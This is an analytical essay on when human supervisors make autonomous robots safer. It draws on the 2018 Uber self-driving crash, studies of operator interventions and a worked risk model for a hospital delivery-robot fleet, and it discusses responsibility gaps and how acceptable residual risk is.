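On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

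The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had earned a reward for good performance. The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

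Uber's engineers had designed the software to rely on the operator. When it detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second, partly to let the operator take over. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

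The supervised car therefore lacked protections that a car without a supervisor would need, which is another reason not to reuse a supervised robot's safety case once the supervisor is removed.

Google had run into the same problem with human supervisors in 2013, when it tested a system that drove on motorways while an employee was meant to stay ready to take over. Videos showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that people found it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". Business Insider reports that the company ended the project after an employee fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour, and then turned to cars that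 need no human supervision.

Google stopped developing a product that depended on a standby driver, while Uber went back to two operators per car and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber's remedy is the better one for a machine that isn't ready to work alone. Google's decision shows that a sleepy driver was a poor substitute for making its cars ready, but not that the cars were ready in 2013.

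### Robots with and without operators

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) measured what an operator adds, using 16 search-and-rescue missions modelled on a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams of robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies that stood in for survivors. Four missions were hour-long cave runs from an earlier event. The other 12 were half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane, with three or four robots and 16 hidden objects. On each of three courses, two expert operators each did one run in which they could direct the robots, then one in which the robots explored by themselves.

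| Result of the 12 new runs | Operator and robots | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety events, such as falls | 2 | 3 |

The operators helped, but seven of the nine extra objects came from one pair of runs. On that course, a narrow gap kept the robots out of one area when they were alone. On another course, the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team did. Five safety events are too few to show which arrangement was safer. Even when the robots were "alone", a person confirmed each object and an observer with an emergency stop followed every robot.

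The clearest case of operators doing harm came in a separate cave run, when they lost confidence in the robots and took over, causing the robots to roll over and damaging their hardware. One operator also admitted to wanting to intervene more when in a bad mood. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less in future. The scores are out of date because robots have improved a great deal since 2022, but better robots also make more of these takeovers unnecessary.

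*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) examines when people step in. In the study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, and each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording up to that moment. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the area the robot covered with the area it would have covered if left alone.

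The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled. The five experts gave it time to recover and stepped in closer to when it was actually stuck. Experts and people with intermediate experience improved the robot's coverage, but the novices made no significant difference, and some of them reduced it. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. The novices were about as confident as the experts, with an average rating of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8, although only 19 of the 27 people answered that question.

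Jiang and colleagues measured coverage, not harm. Their participants also knew that the robot would probably run into trouble within minutes, so the study didn't test Bainbridge's problem of staying alert for weeks. A hospital's night technician would face that problem and also have to judge when to step in.

A human supervisor needs to be able to fix the problems they notice. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues tested how well people can do this remotely in laboratories where robots run experiments (*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, November 2026). Six people with little experience used a 3D mouse to steer a robot arm and fix three staged faults: an interrupted transfer of a vial, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They succeeded in 70.5% of attempts when one knob controlled every movement, and in 80.4% when separate keys controlled some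 of the rotations. With only 86 attempts, that difference could be chance. Even with the separate keys, about one attempt in five failed, for example because the arm hit something or overreached.

In a second task, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half of the attempts succeeded in the first two rounds, but everyone succeeded in the sixth. Practice helps, but a technician who rescues a real robot twice a year may be close to a beginner each time. The robot in Wu and colleagues' study also waited for help, which a robot rolling towards a staircase would not do.

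### When a supervisor makes the robot safer

A supervisor prevents some drastic mistakes and causes others. Let *r* be the rate at which the robot would make drastic mistakes alone, *c* the share of them that the supervisor catches in time, and *h* the rate at which the supervisor causes new ones. The rate with a supervisor is:

(1 − *c*) × *r* + *h*

Supervision therefore makes the robot safer only if *c* × *r* is greater than *h*.

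Suppose the technician notices 75% of the robot's drastic mistakes in time, and 80% of the rescues work. Then *c* is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. If the technician also takes over needlessly once every 100 hours, and 1 in 5,000 of those takeovers ends in a drastic mistake, then *h* is 2 per million hours. The table also gives results for a less attentive technician, who catches only 20%.

| Drastic mistakes per million hours, robot alone | With a supervisor who catches 60% | With a supervisor who catches 20% |
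|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The first row describes a robot exactly at the hospital's limit of one drastic mistake in 100,000 hours. It is allowed to work alone, but the attentive technician would prevent four drastic mistakes per million hours. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day runs for 730,000 hours a year, so removing that technician would lead to about three more drastic mistakes a year. Meeting the harm limit therefore doesn't show that removing the supervisor is harmless.

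In the last row, the same technician more than doubles the danger. The break-even point is *r* = *h*/*c*, which is 3.3 per million hours for the attentive technician and 10 for the other. As the robot improves, the technician has less to catch and, if Bainbridge is right, will also catch a smaller share of it.

The hospital can change these numbers before it decides. A technician who can stop the robots but not steer them will cause very few drastic mistakes where stopping is safe. This brings *h* close to zero, so even an inattentive technician is better than none, and the argument for removing the technician is then about money. The needless takeovers in the cave and the tunnels involved steering, which gives people many more ways to make mistakes.

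Measuring *c* and *h* directly would take far too long. To show with 95% confidence that *h* is below 2 per million hours, the hospital would need 1.5 million hours without a drastic mistake by the technician. Instead, it could replay each takeover in simulation, as Jiang and colleagues did, to see what the robot would have done alone. It could estimate *c* by giving technicians simulated emergencies without warning in the middle of a night shift, because a test at the start of a training day would make them look much more alert than they normally are.

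### When nobody can intervene in time

Some mistakes happen too fast for any supervisor to intervene, so *c* is effectively zero for them. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Robot cars can't count on people* (2017) describes a Stanford experiment in which most drivers who were playing a game on a phone needed more than five seconds to regain control of the car. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in five seconds, so even a dedicated technician watching a screen can't stop it before it hits a child who steps out one metre ahead.

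Distance can also prevent people from supervising a robot in real time. Radio signals take roughly 35 to 52 minutes to reach Jupiter's moon Europa, so a robot there would wait more than an hour for a reply from Earth. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes and its signals took about eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when controllers learned that the descent had begun.

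A space agency can either send a robot that handles such moments alone or give up the mission. This choice is easier than the hospital's, because a failed landing destroys a machine and hurts nobody. Bainbridge applied a stricter rule to nuclear reactors, where a failure can develop within seconds. A reactor needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

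The hospital can apply this rule to each kind of mistake separately. Collisions and falls happen within a second or two, so the backup brake has to prevent them whether or not anyone is watching. The supervising technician can help more with slow problems, such as a robot that is gradually losing track of its position or has left a trail of spilled medicine, so removing the supervisor matters most for these.

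### Objections on principle

Some people would reject full autonomy even if the data supported it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow with a system's autonomy, because each bit of control people give up adds another way for things to go wrong. They cite a night in 1980 when US warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People found that the report was false by checking it against other warning systems.

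The example is strong evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. The officers had a few minutes, independent sources to check and strong reason to pay attention, so they were likely to catch the error. A technician watching ten delivery robots has none of these advantages. Mitchell and colleagues also write mainly about software agents, and they define full autonomy as a system's ability to write and run its own code without human constraints. A delivery robot with a frozen policy and a fixed operating domain cannot do this, so their argument applies much more strongly to a robot that rewrites its own skills.

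Eide and Holt refuse to define a route to A5, ARC's top level, but better evidence could change that. Their refusal also concerns robots with no limits on where they may work, so it doesn't settle whether one robot can carry linen on the third floor unsupervised.

Responsibility is a harder problem. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. If a machine injures someone and nobody could have predicted or controlled what it did, blaming its maker or owner seems unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless. With a supervisor, at least one person was supposed to prevent the injury.

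After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the car's human supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule against using a phone. But the NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight, and noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

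A supervisor can thus hide a responsibility gap without closing it. The hospital could name in advance the person who approves the robots' unsupervised work, and agree with the supplier on who compensates anyone the robots injure, so that an injured patient has someone to hold to account and someone who must pay. People who think every serious injury should be traceable to someone who saw the danger and failed to act will still object, because this arrangement doesn't provide such a person. But whenever the robot is safer alone, providing one means accepting more injuries.

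### The cost of keeping the supervisor

Keeping a supervisor when the robot is safer alone can do considerable harm. If the robot alone makes one drastic mistake per million hours and the supervised robot makes 2.4, the fleet of 100 robots makes about one more drastic mistake each year the technician stays. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made a similar case for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, allowing cars that were slightly safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

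The case for removing the supervisor is weakest on whether the machine really is safer. By the 3/*n* rule, the robots would have to run for 3 million hours without a drastic mistake to show that they make no more than one per million hours, which would take the whole fleet about four years. Until then, the hospital would mostly be inferring the unsupervised record that it compares with its supervised one.

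Removing the supervisor may also benefit some people and harm others. Suppose removing the technician prevents two injuries a year to porters, who were hit when the technician took over needlessly, but causes one a year to a patient. There are fewer injuries overall, but the injured patient might reasonably ask who agreed to the exchange.

### Accepting the risk that remains

No useful robot is free of risk, with or without a supervisor, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (October 2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues address this problem for robots that keep learning for as long as they operate. They argue that nobody can make such a robot's behaviour match human values completely, because people disagree about values and change them over time, and engineers may not be able to encode them in full. Developers should therefore work out when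 the remaining failures would be acceptable.

Their model is a playground. Its designers can't stop every fall, but they can limit the height of the equipment, soften the ground and remove sharp edges. van Lier and colleagues would accept the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after such precautions, on three conditions:

- **Limited:** there are credible limits to the harm, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible it is, and how many people it could affect.
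- **Justified:** those in charge can defend the risk publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain redress.
- **Modifiable:** people can revise the judgement when conditions change, as when hotter summers made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

They insist that low probability alone "does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable". This is more workable if it means that the hospital must also have taken every reasonable precaution. Read literally, it would rule out every robot that could make a drastic mistake, since drastic mistakes are irreversible by definition, and even a tired porter pushing a hospital trolley. The precaution requirement goes beyond the harm limit. A robot could meet the limit at full speed, but if slowing down near bedrooms would halve the risk for a few seconds' delay, the hospital should slow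 it down.

The second condition is another reason to give patients a say. Patients who keep using a corridor with robots in it haven't necessarily agreed to the risk, because they may not know about it, or may have no other way to reach the X-ray department.

van Lier and colleagues do not argue for removing people altogether. They want robots to work where human intervention remains effective and somebody can shut the robot down or return it to a safe state. A delivery robot without a supervisor could meet much of this requirement with a large stop button that anyone in the corridor can press. A robot on an empty ward at night could not, so there the hospital would have to rely on the robot's own safe fallback.

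The hospital could easily stop meeting the third condition by accident. If it dismisses its technicians once the robots work alone, within a few years nobody there will know how to supervise them. Bainbridge warned of this problem in 1983, when the people monitoring automated plants still had skills from running them by hand. The next generation would lack those skills. The hospital can't lower a robot's autonomy if nobody knows how to supervise it, so it should keep a few technicians in practice on a simulator.
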